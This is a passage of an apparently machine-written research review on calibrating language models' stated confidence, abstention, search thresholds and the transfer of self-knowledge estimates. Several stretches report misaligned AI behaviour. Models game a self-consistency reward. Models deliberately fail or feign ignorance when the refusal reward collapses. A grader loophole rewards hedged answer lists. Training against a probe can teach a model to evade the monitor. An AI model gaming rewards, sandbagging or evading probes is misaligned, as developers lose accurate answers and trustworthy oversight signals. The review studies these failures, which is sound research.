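A model that almost never writes "30%" as its confidence will hardly move towards it, even if that value would get the highest reward. Training can still lower the calibration error by shifting the model's stated confidence among a few high values. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

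Che and colleagues recommend that a model always report its confidence, because abstention as an action can collapse. They show that the Brier score moves a reported confidence c towards the true probability p with a gradient of 2(p − c), which doesn't shrink just because c is near 0 or 1. But their proof applies to a confidence that varies continuously. When the model chooses among written numbers, the gradient for a rarely chosen number shrinks for much the same reason as it does for a rare abstention.

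Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before RL:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each reply gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 or 0, depending on whether that reply was right. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, the targets are 0.7 for right replies and 0.2 for wrong ones, which average 0.4.
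3. The researchers select equal numbers of replies for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the confidence targets from all the selected replies, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error on the eight maths tests fell from 0.145 to 0.086, while its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. AUROC improved for all five RL methods tested. The preparation requires 50 answers per training question but adds no computation when the model is used afterwards.

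### Turning a stated confidence into an action

Once a model states a calibrated confidence, its developer can apply Chow's rule to that confidence outside the model and change the penalty without retraining.

The same confidence can trigger a search. Suppose that searching first and then answering gives a chance r of being right, and that each search loses s points. If the search is worth making at all, the system should answer directly when

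c > r − s / (1 + L),

and search otherwise. With r = 85% and s = 0.1, the choices are as follows, assuming that the system has to answer once it has searched:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer directly | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 80% | Search |
| 3 | Above 82.5% | Search |
| 9 | Above 90% | Abstain |

A system that asked for a new confidence after the search could still abstain. None of the rewards in this section trains the model to estimate r, so the developer has to measure it or train a separate predictor.

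If the model states its confidence before it answers, the system can search without waiting for a full answer, but the model then has to estimate its chance of being right without seeing that answer.

A threshold is also less useful when the model uses few confidence values. If it reports only 85%, 90% or 95%, every threshold below 85% has the same effect, so lowering the penalty from 4 to 1 doesn't change which questions the system answers.

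Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should report confidence when a question can't be answered from the information available. The model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or offer a guess with confidence near 0. Either could count as honest, depending on how the developer grades the reply. But a system that searches only when confidence is low would search after the guess and stop after "not enough information", even if one search would find the missing fact.

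## Does the internal signal stay truthful under training?

A developer may want a model's stated confidence to match how often its answers are right (calibration) or to match its internal uncertainty. Yona and colleagues call the second kind of match faithful uncertainty. Under their definition, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one.

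Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On fifty of them it gives the same answer at every attempt, and 42 of those answers are right. On the other fifty, its answer agrees with only 40% of its further attempts, and 18 are right. It could state its confidence in any of these ways:

| Stated confidence on the two groups | Average gap from accuracy | Average gap from internal agreement |
|---|---|---|
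| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100% and 40% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 84% and 36% | 0 | 0.10 |

The top row is calibrated but unfaithful, and the middle row is faithful but overconfident. No choice of numbers can be both calibrated and faithful, because this model's answers agree with each other more often than they are correct.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, since a model can report its own uncertainty without knowing what is true. The remaining errors are "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. But Chow's rule requires the probability that an answer is correct, which a faithful confidence may not match. With a penalty of L = 9, a faithful confidence of 100% on the first group would lead the system to answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A developer would have to rescale faithful confidences before acting on them.

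It is also unclear what counts as a model's internal uncertainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three ways of estimating it to the same reasoning texts and got different results for how faithful the models were. There may be no single internal signal for a model to report. Training a model to reason did not by itself make its stated confidence more faithful.

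### Rewarding a match with internal uncertainty

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning to bring a model's hedges into line with the uncertainty it already has. This requires no labels for which answers are right. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use RL instead. Their model writes a confidence c, from 0 to 1, after every sentence. They estimate the internal confidence g as follows:

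1. The model answers the same question 20 more times.
2. A larger model judges whether the original sentence is consistent with each new answer.
3. A consistent answer counts as 1, an unclear one as 0.5 and a contradictory one as 0. The average is g.

With 14 consistent answers, 2 unclear and 4 contradictory, g is 0.75. Apart from some points for correct formatting, the reward for a one-sentence answer is

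12 × [1 − (c − g)²] + [1 − (c − z)²] + z,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Faithfulness therefore carries far more weight than calibration and correctness.

The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question. After each answer, the model predicts how well its stated confidences match its internal ones. The actual score is the share of sentences for which c is within 0.10 of g. The training program computes

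Z = 1 − (predicted score − actual score)²,

and, if an answer's faithfulness is above the group's average, multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Take two answers that are both perfectly faithful and 0.5 points above average. If the model predicted a score of 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, their advantages become about 1.00 and 0.68. Training reinforces both, but favours the one the model judged accurately.

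Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten question sets. On their faithfulness scale, 1 is perfect, and a confidence unrelated to the internal one would score 0.5.

| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Squared error of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on hedges | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| RL without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
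| RL with the feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on hedges | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| RL without the feedback | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RL with the feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

A separate model then turned the numbers into hedged sentences, which scored 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. When prompted to hedge carefully, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

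The paper reports a gain of up to 63% over ordinary RL. The 63% gain was on Qwen, which ordinary RL had made less faithful, while the gain on Llama was 9%. Ordinary RL often produced malformed text in these experiments, so part of the Qwen gain may come from avoiding a training failure.

The gain also depended on the exact formula. When Liu and colleagues used the plain difference in Z instead of its square, Llama scored 0.77, the same as without the feedback. Two other versions scored 0.62 and 0.74. If the model became more faithful because it learned to judge itself, small changes in the formula should matter less.

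The last column compares the model's internal confidence, rather than its stated confidence, with the truth. For Llama, adding the feedback raised this error from 0.20 to 0.26. A constant internal confidence of 41% would have given a lower error, 0.41 × 0.59 ≈ 0.24. Llama had therefore become better at reporting its internal confidence, even though that confidence was less accurate as a probability than a constant. For Qwen, both the internal confidence and the reporting improved.

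### Rewarding agreement with itself

The reward in Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, has no term for truth at all. In each round, the model proposes 50 to 60 tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and

reward = share of the eight judgments that agree with the majority.

If the task is to state the weather on a given day in 2050, seven votes for "infeasible" and one for "feasible" earn 0.875. Eight votes for "feasible" earn 1, although all eight are wrong.

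Models raised agreement without improving their self-knowledge. Kale and Dhami noticed during training that the models proposed tasks that were too simple or too complex, with wording that made agreement more likely. They added filters to remove near-duplicates, tasks with telltale words such as "video", and badly formed text. The filters make the tasks less trivial, but they don't check whether the judgments are right.

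After 30 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with its own earlier labels rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. The 28% gain in the paper's abstract is Llama's relative improvement. This test again measures consistency, so it can't show whether the models became more truthful.

A second test used 1,000 outside questions, half of them unanswerable. Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. This is better evidence, but if F1 measures how well a model identifies unanswerable questions, calling every question unanswerable would score 66.7%, so a model could gain several points by using that label more often.

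The published settings list a temperature of 0 for the self-judgments, which raises another doubt. At that temperature a model always chooses its most probable token, so its eight judgments should be almost identical and earn nearly the full reward, whatever the judgment is. If the listing is correct, the reward could not have depended much on how stable the model's self-knowledge was.

### Probes as rewards

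A probe offers a reward that depends on what a model represents internally but still has a link to the truth, because its developer fits it to graded examples. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their system works as follows:

1. Gemma writes long factual replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the claims and checks them with web search.
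2. One probe learns from these labels to locate claims, and another to estimate the chance that a claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct it and writes a short note.
4. Two further probes score the note, one for retractions and one for corrections. RL rewards the score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

A retraction is easier to write than a correction, so the researchers added a constraint that pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. They estimated that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

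Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system wrote 32 versions of each note and kept the best:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Notes placed in the text change what the model writes next | 35 |
| The notes themselves resolve false claims | 13 |

The trained model by itself accounts for only the first 10 points of the reduction. Without notes in the running text, the reduction was 31%, and the untrained model did about as well when it had both the probes and the notes. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing a model its mistakes while it was still writing.

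Prasad and colleagues checked whether the trained model was simply making fewer claims. Without notes in the text, it made 63.4 checkable claims per reply, compared with 63.6 before training. With notes, it made 59.1, so greater caution may account for some of the 35 points. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to resolve 42% of the ones the probes caught. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so some of its fact-checking errors could have raised the score, although the researchers audited the labels by hand.

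### Why the probes read the unchanged model

During training, the reward probes read the activations of the original, unchanged Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so only the text could affect the score. If the probes had read the trained model's own activations, the reward could have risen without the notes improving, because training could have changed the weights so that the same bad notes produced activations the probes scored highly.

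*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice problems, uses a frozen copy for the same reason. So does *Drop the Act* (2026), which uses a probe to discourage reasoning steps that are only for show.

Even with the unchanged model, training can still produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this after 360 steps. Their reward probes selected notes equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's, which suggests that training hadn't degraded the signal. They warn that further optimization might change that.

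Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, studied what happens to probes under this kind of pressure in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their language-model experiments concerned sycophancy, cheating on tasks and harmful content, not knowledge estimates. When training could adjust a model's activations directly to lower a probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, even where the unwanted behaviour had gone. The activations usually still contained information about the behaviour in another form, which a newly fitted probe could detect. When training could not adjust the activations in this way, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

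Fel and colleagues caution, citing earlier work, that training against a probe can teach a model to evade the probe while the unwanted behaviour continues. This can happen whether or not training can adjust the activations directly. In their own tests on harmful content, rewards read from a frozen copy of the starting model led to less harmful replies at the same level of usefulness than rewards from continually updated probes. They also kept the trained model's activations easier to monitor.

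A probe can go out of date even when the reward is unrelated to it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model with RL on a coding reward. Over the run, the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore avoided about half of the drop.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a case in which training made the model's output false. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, and it was rewarded for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. In ten runs, it learned to answer "derivable" on most of the underivable problems. A probe fitted before training still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cut-off, the probe labelled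 55% to 98% of the underivable problems "derivable", the same error the model made.

The internal signal still distinguished true answers from false ones, but it was no longer calibrated. A developer who kept using the old threshold would have concluded that the model represented its false answers as true, while a few newly labelled problems would have shown that the signal still separated them from the true ones. The reward in this experiment didn't depend on the probe, so the result gives little evidence about probes that supply the reward.

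### Hedged wording and AI graders

Another language model usually has to grade free-form answers, and its instructions can allow answers that don't commit to a single option. Liu and colleagues' grading criterion is whether a reply "contains text semantically equivalent to any of the ground truth options". Read literally, this criterion accepts "Sterling Holloway, or possibly Sebastian Cabot or George Sanders" as a correct answer to the question about the snake.

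Their reward would even favour such a list. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and agrees with 60% of its other attempts. Stating 60% confidence earns an average of 12 + 0.76 + 0.6 = 13.36. If the model instead lists three candidates that are sure to include the right answer and states 100% confidence, the list is consistent with all its attempts and contains the answer, so it earns 12 + 1 + 1 = 14.

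This is inferred from the grading rule. Liu and colleagues do not report that their models did it, and the rise in Llama's accuracy from 31% to 41% could have other causes. Counting the candidate answers in each reply before and after training would help settle the question. Requiring one final answer and grading only that would close the loophole.

Yona and colleagues raise a related worry, again as an argument rather than a finding. A model could learn to hedge in response to simple cues, such as a rare name in the question, without using its internal uncertainty. Its hedges could still look well placed on a test where it often gets questions about rare names wrong. To check whether a hedge depends on internal uncertainty, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state while keeping the question the same, and see whether the hedge changes.

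### Claiming ignorance of what the model knows

Feigned ignorance, by contrast, has been observed. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths problems, which it got right about 70% of the time when it answered. They used a ternary reward and varied the penalty for wrong answers between runs. In the two runs that collapsed, the penalty was about 9, judging by their published ratios, and the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems.

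At a penalty of 9, Chow's rule requires 90% confidence, so a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by declining every problem. "I don't know" is still a false report for most of these problems. In another run, with a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering even though its initial accuracy was slightly below the 75% threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that accuracy can improve during training, and if it passes the threshold before attempts become too rare, the reward starts to favour answering.

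The models that collapsed in Che and colleagues' work also refused questions they could answer. In Tan and colleagues' work, badly designed confidence scores led models to fail on purpose.

None of this shows that a model intends to hide what it knows, because training can reward it more for saying "I don't know" than for answering, even when it knows the answer. Refusals look the same whether or not the model knows the answer, but a developer can detect the problem by making the model answer a sample of the questions it declined and grading the results.

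## Does the skill carry over to new subjects and models?

Developers train a knowledge estimate on questions they can grade, but users ask about other subjects, set other kinds of task and ask questions that nobody could answer. The model also changes with each new version. After such a change, the estimate may still rank right answers above wrong ones (good discrimination) while its numbers are too high or too low (poor calibration). Even if the ranking remains accurate, the model can wrongly answer or abstain.

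### New subjects

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, were the first to state this problem clearly for question answering. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in the Wikipedia passages of SQuAD. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other sets, some of which use news articles or web pages. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the set, so abstaining on every unfamiliar question would have lost many correct answers.

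The model's own probabilities were a poor guide to which answers to keep. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other sets. With L = 1, giving such an answer earns 0.6 points on average on SQuAD and loses 0.1 on the other sets. Mixing questions from different sources caused the problem. When all the test questions came from one source, the probabilities did about as well as the remedy that Kamath and colleagues proposed.

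That remedy is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from seven numbers: the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data came from SQuAD and a third question set that was not in the test.

| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's probability | 48% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 54% |
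| Classifier trained on SQuAD and a third set | 56% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% |

Without passage length as an input, the best classifier's coverage fell from 56% to 52%. Longer passages contain more possible wrong answers, but typical lengths also differ between question sets, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise which set a question came from.

Newer models can learn estimates that transfer better. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to predict whether a given answer is correct, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 question sets. They mainly measured calibration and discrimination. The estimates worked about as well on social science questions as in other fields, even though the training data included almost no social science.

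Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on expert multiple-choice questions, school maths and trivia. They then tested it on three sets it had not seen:

| Unseen set | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
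| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Discrimination improved on all three, but by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.17 on the kinds of question used in training. Calibration got worse on the misconceptions, possibly because of how the researchers set the confidence targets. They measured how often the model's sampled answers agreed, then converted this into a probability using the model's accuracy on the training questions. If a model repeats a popular misconception every time, high agreement no longer indicates high accuracy.

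R-Tuning, which trains a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, has had mixed results on new subjects and tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subjects in a question set and tested on the other half. R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On ParaRel, it scored 77.3 against 64.1 for LLaMA-13B, but 74.6 against 78.1 for LLaMA-7B. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But average precision also rises with plain accuracy, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When An and Xu measured whether the model answered or refused, one that had learned to refuse on ParaRel lost well over half of its right answers on trivia.

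Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the final action. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a ternary reward on short medical questions, then tested it on clinical cases about ten times as long. Both sets were multiple choice, with "I don't know" as an extra option.

| Penalty (L) | Short questions: answered | Short questions: wrong | Clinical cases: answered | Clinical cases: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
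| 1 | 53.8% | 21.9% | 75.6% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 5.2% | 26.0% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

At L = 1, the model answered far more of the clinical cases than of the other set and gave 50% more wrong answers. It also gave more right answers, so its net score was 10 points per hundred questions on both sets. Whether this counts as successful transfer depends on what the developer needs, since a hospital that had accepted an error rate of 22% would not be content with 33%.

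The abstentions remained well targeted. A version trained without a penalty got 36% right on the clinical cases that the L = 1 model declined, compared with 52.5% on all the clinical cases. On the short questions, it got 38% and 50%. But moving from one set of medical exam questions to another is a fairly easy test.

### New kinds of task

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia alone to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question, before answering. They then applied it to other tasks and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and Python.

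| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Predicting a missing word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Discrimination was above chance everywhere, and on the new tasks it generally improved with model size. Calibration carried over badly. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked problems very well, but the squared error of its estimates was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks. On word prediction, the same version gave nearly every question a low score, so a system with a fixed threshold would have abstained on most of them. Training on more tasks helped with school maths, but the estimates went from mostly too low to too high.

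With RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and accurate stated confidence, ranking again carried over better than calibration. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets, including maths, science and common sense. Its average AUROC was 0.68, almost the same as its 0.69 on HotpotQA, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A model trained only for correctness did much worse on the new datasets, with an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.46. A separate classifier nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, but its AUROC on the new datasets was only 0.58.

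Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why RLCR transfers better than the classifier. The model writes out its reasoning about its uncertainty, its confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy improves during RL, and it can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answers. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When the model was trained on maths, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RL gave the best calibration on new tasks but lowered accuracy on them, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew.

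The skill can fail to carry over when the question about confidence is asked in a different form. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Practice at this did not help models state their confidence as a percentage, or vice versa, which suggests that the two tasks don't draw on the same knowledge estimate. After training on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for stated confidence on the three unseen sets changed by −0.02. Training on both tasks together raised it to between 0.66 and 0.79. In Llama-3.1-70B, joint training also improved stated confidence, but it made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

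Probes transfer worst to new tasks. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested them on ten question sets with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When trained and tested on the same set, probes in Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for maths. Most scores on other sets were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which can't fall below 0.5 and counts a reversed signal as a success. The transferred probes rarely beat a simple score based on token probabilities, which is a more useful baseline than 0.5. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

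*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Probes trained on different tasks had little similarity, and those pushed to use few features had few in common. Combining several probes did not make them transfer reliably either. By contrast, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many varied question sets and found evidence of a shared representation of truth. Variety in training may explain part of this disagreement, because a probe trained on many sets has to rely on what they share rather than on anything that happens to separate right answers from wrong ones in a single set.

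Changing the model's weights also helps the skill carry over. Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on multiple-choice questions and tested them on the same kind of questions without the answer options. A probe on the unchanged model transferred poorly. An estimator trained by adjusting the model's weights did better, even compared with a probe trained directly on the open-ended questions.

### New reasons for not answering

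A model that has learned to abstain when it lacks a fact may still answer a question that has no answer. Kamath and colleagues set a threshold on their classifier's score to detect questions that the accompanying passage didn't answer. This handled 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response. Training the question-answering model on such unanswerable questions also barely improved its ability to abstain on unfamiliar subjects.

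Results on later models look much better. Kapoor and colleagues found that their trained estimators assigned lower confidence to unanswerable questions than an untrained model did, though they report the shift in confidence and not how often a model abstained correctly. R-Tuned models refused nearly all of the unanswerable questions in their tests. Song, Shi and Zhao trained models to refuse impossible maths problems, and those models also refused more often on factual questions.

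These tests differ in how easy it is to recognise that a question is unanswerable. The wording alone shows that something is wrong with asking why mice can catch cats. The unanswerable questions that Kamath and colleagues' classifier failed on look like ordinary ones, and a reader has to check the passage to find the problem. Their model was also much weaker, so the comparison doesn't settle how much the wording matters. But a test made of odd-looking questions can't show that a model has noticed a missing fact.

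Ambiguous requests are probably harder still, because a model that always interprets a request the same way appears confident even when another reading is possible. Training on missing facts doesn't teach the model to look for a second reading. The transfer experiments on P(IK), R-Tuning, RLCR and ternary rewards did not test ambiguous requests separately, so they don't show whether any of these methods would help.

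### New models and later versions

An estimator built on one model can sometimes predict whether another model's answers are correct. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B distinguished LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B did. A developer with some graded answers from each of several models could therefore use one strong open model to estimate the reliability of them all, including those available only through an API.

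Refusal training carries over less well between models. Cheng and colleagues' Llama-2 model did worse when its "I don't know" labels came from Mistral's mistakes instead of its own. This is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' result because the tasks differ. Their estimator judges whether a finished answer is true, and a better-informed model can do that for any model's answers. A model that refuses has to predict which questions it will get wrong, and another model gets different ones wrong.

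Later versions of the same model raise a similar problem, because probes can go out of date during RL fine-tuning. The action thresholds may also need checking after an update, since it changes which questions the model can answer correctly.

The models trained in these transfer tests are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. P(IK) transferred better in larger models, which is some reason to expect progress.

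### Self-knowledge or surface cues?

When an estimate carries over, the model may be using a general estimate of its own knowledge. Or training may have taught it cues, such as rare names or the style of exam questions, that also go with errors in the new setting. Both can produce a good AUROC, so telling them apart requires experiments that keep the cues fixed while changing whether the answer is right or whether the model has learned it.

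Kapoor and colleagues compare the second possibility to judging a friend's mistakes in several foreign languages without speaking any of them. You only need to recognise each language and remember how often the friend gets it wrong. To test for this, they kept the questions and grades in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones. The estimator could then learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not how to judge an answer. It did about as well as a probe, and significantly worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. The skill therefore comes partly from recognising the topic and partly from judging the answer.

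The result for probes is more troubling, because a probe can predict errors reasonably well without detecting any information found only inside the answering model. Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. These classifiers were competitive with a probe on the answering model's own activations.

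Some probes do detect more than the topic. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a probe chose among 30 answers the model had given to the same question, so cues in the question couldn't help it choose. The probe's choices were more accurate than the model's usual answers, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions that the model only occasionally got right. But these probes were tested on the kind of task they had been trained on, so the result doesn't show that the signal transfers.

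Kadavath and colleagues came closest to separating what a model knows from how a question looks. They compared two models trained on different text and picked out the trivia questions that only one of them got right.

| | Average P(IK) on questions only A got right | Average P(IK) on questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46% | 41% |
| Model B | 41% | 48% |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer. Both models saw identical wording, so a shared sense of which questions are hard can't explain why they were more confident on different questions. However, the differences are only 5 to 7 points, and each model could still be relying partly on cues in the questions if it had learned which topics it tends to get right.

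In a further test, model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, but A had no such advantage in predicting its own. When the researchers trained both models to predict B's successes, B reached an AUROC of 0.872 and A reached 0.846. Both reached 0.863 when trained to predict A's.

Later work also suggests that models have little private access to their own abilities. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour. The average of other models' self-predictions matched a given model's behaviour better than its own self-prediction did (a score of 0.35 against 0.24). Averaging favours the group because it cancels out individual errors, but self-reports also added little once the researchers accounted for behaviour that models share. Predicting behaviour is a broader task than predicting whether an answer will be right, so this is only indirect evidence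 about how well models estimate what they know.

The two explanations can also overlap. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the finding that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. A model can therefore report on its knowledge without examining that knowledge. Recognising a name is a cue that depends on the particular model's training data.

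Together, the experiments suggest that recognising topics explains a good deal of successful transfer, judging the written answer explains more, and knowledge that only the model has seems to add little. An estimate based on the answer as well as the question would therefore be safer for unfamiliar subjects than one based on the question alone. P(IK)'s excellent AUROC on arithmetic is a weak counterexample, because the size of the numbers in a problem indicates how hard it is.

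A cleaner experiment would use invented people. A developer could make up 200 of them, teach a model the birthplaces of a random 100, and mention the other 100 equally often without saying where they were born. The names in both groups would then be equally familiar, and the questions about them would look alike. The model's confidence would rise only for the first group if it depends on knowing the birthplace, and for both groups if it depends on recognizing the name.

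### Thresholds for searching and asking

Even if a model's estimate of what it knows transfers perfectly, that estimate isn't enough to decide when to search, because the decision also depends on how good the search engine is. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 3, each search has a penalty of 0.1, and the model must answer once it has searched.

| Model's confidence | If searching makes 85% of answers right | If searching makes 60% right |
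|---|---|---|
| 78% | Search (+0.30) | Answer directly (+0.12) |
| 60% | Search (+0.30) | Abstain (0) |

The model's confidence is equally accurate in both columns, but the best action differs between them in each row. If a developer tuned the threshold on Wikipedia and then connected the model to a badly indexed company archive, the model would search when it should answer or abstain.

In Chen and colleagues' results, a fixed threshold led to similar search rates on two question sets, although searching was much more useful on one of them. Their system searches when the model's answer has too low a probability, and it does not assess whether a search would help. With the same cut-off, Qwen2.5-72B searched for 73% of HotpotQA questions and 70% of WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Always searching raised the share of exact matches on HotpotQA from 25% to 40%. On WebQuestions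 it lowered the share from 25% to 23%, although a more lenient measure of word overlap rose slightly.

How often a model searches also depends on its size. On trivia, the 7-billion-parameter version searched for 79% of questions at that cut-off and the 72-billion-parameter version for 54%. Some of this difference is desirable because the larger model knows more. But on WebQuestions, always searching raised the smaller model's score by 2 points and lowered the larger model's by 2, so a cut-off that suits one may not suit the other.

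The value of a clarifying question depends on the user in the same way. Suppose a reply would raise the chance of a correct answer to 95%, which is worth 0.8 points at the same penalty, and the model loses 0.5 points for interrupting. Asking then earns a net 0.3 points. If 40% of users leave without replying, and the model earns nothing from them, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.02, so abstaining becomes slightly better even though the model is just as uncertain about the request.

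A policy can also learn to ask questions that suit only one setting, as Deng and colleagues' small model did when it was trained with another model's grades as its reward. So a developer who moves a search or clarification policy to a new setting must remeasure how often a search or a reply leads to a correct answer, even if the model's confidence needs no correction.
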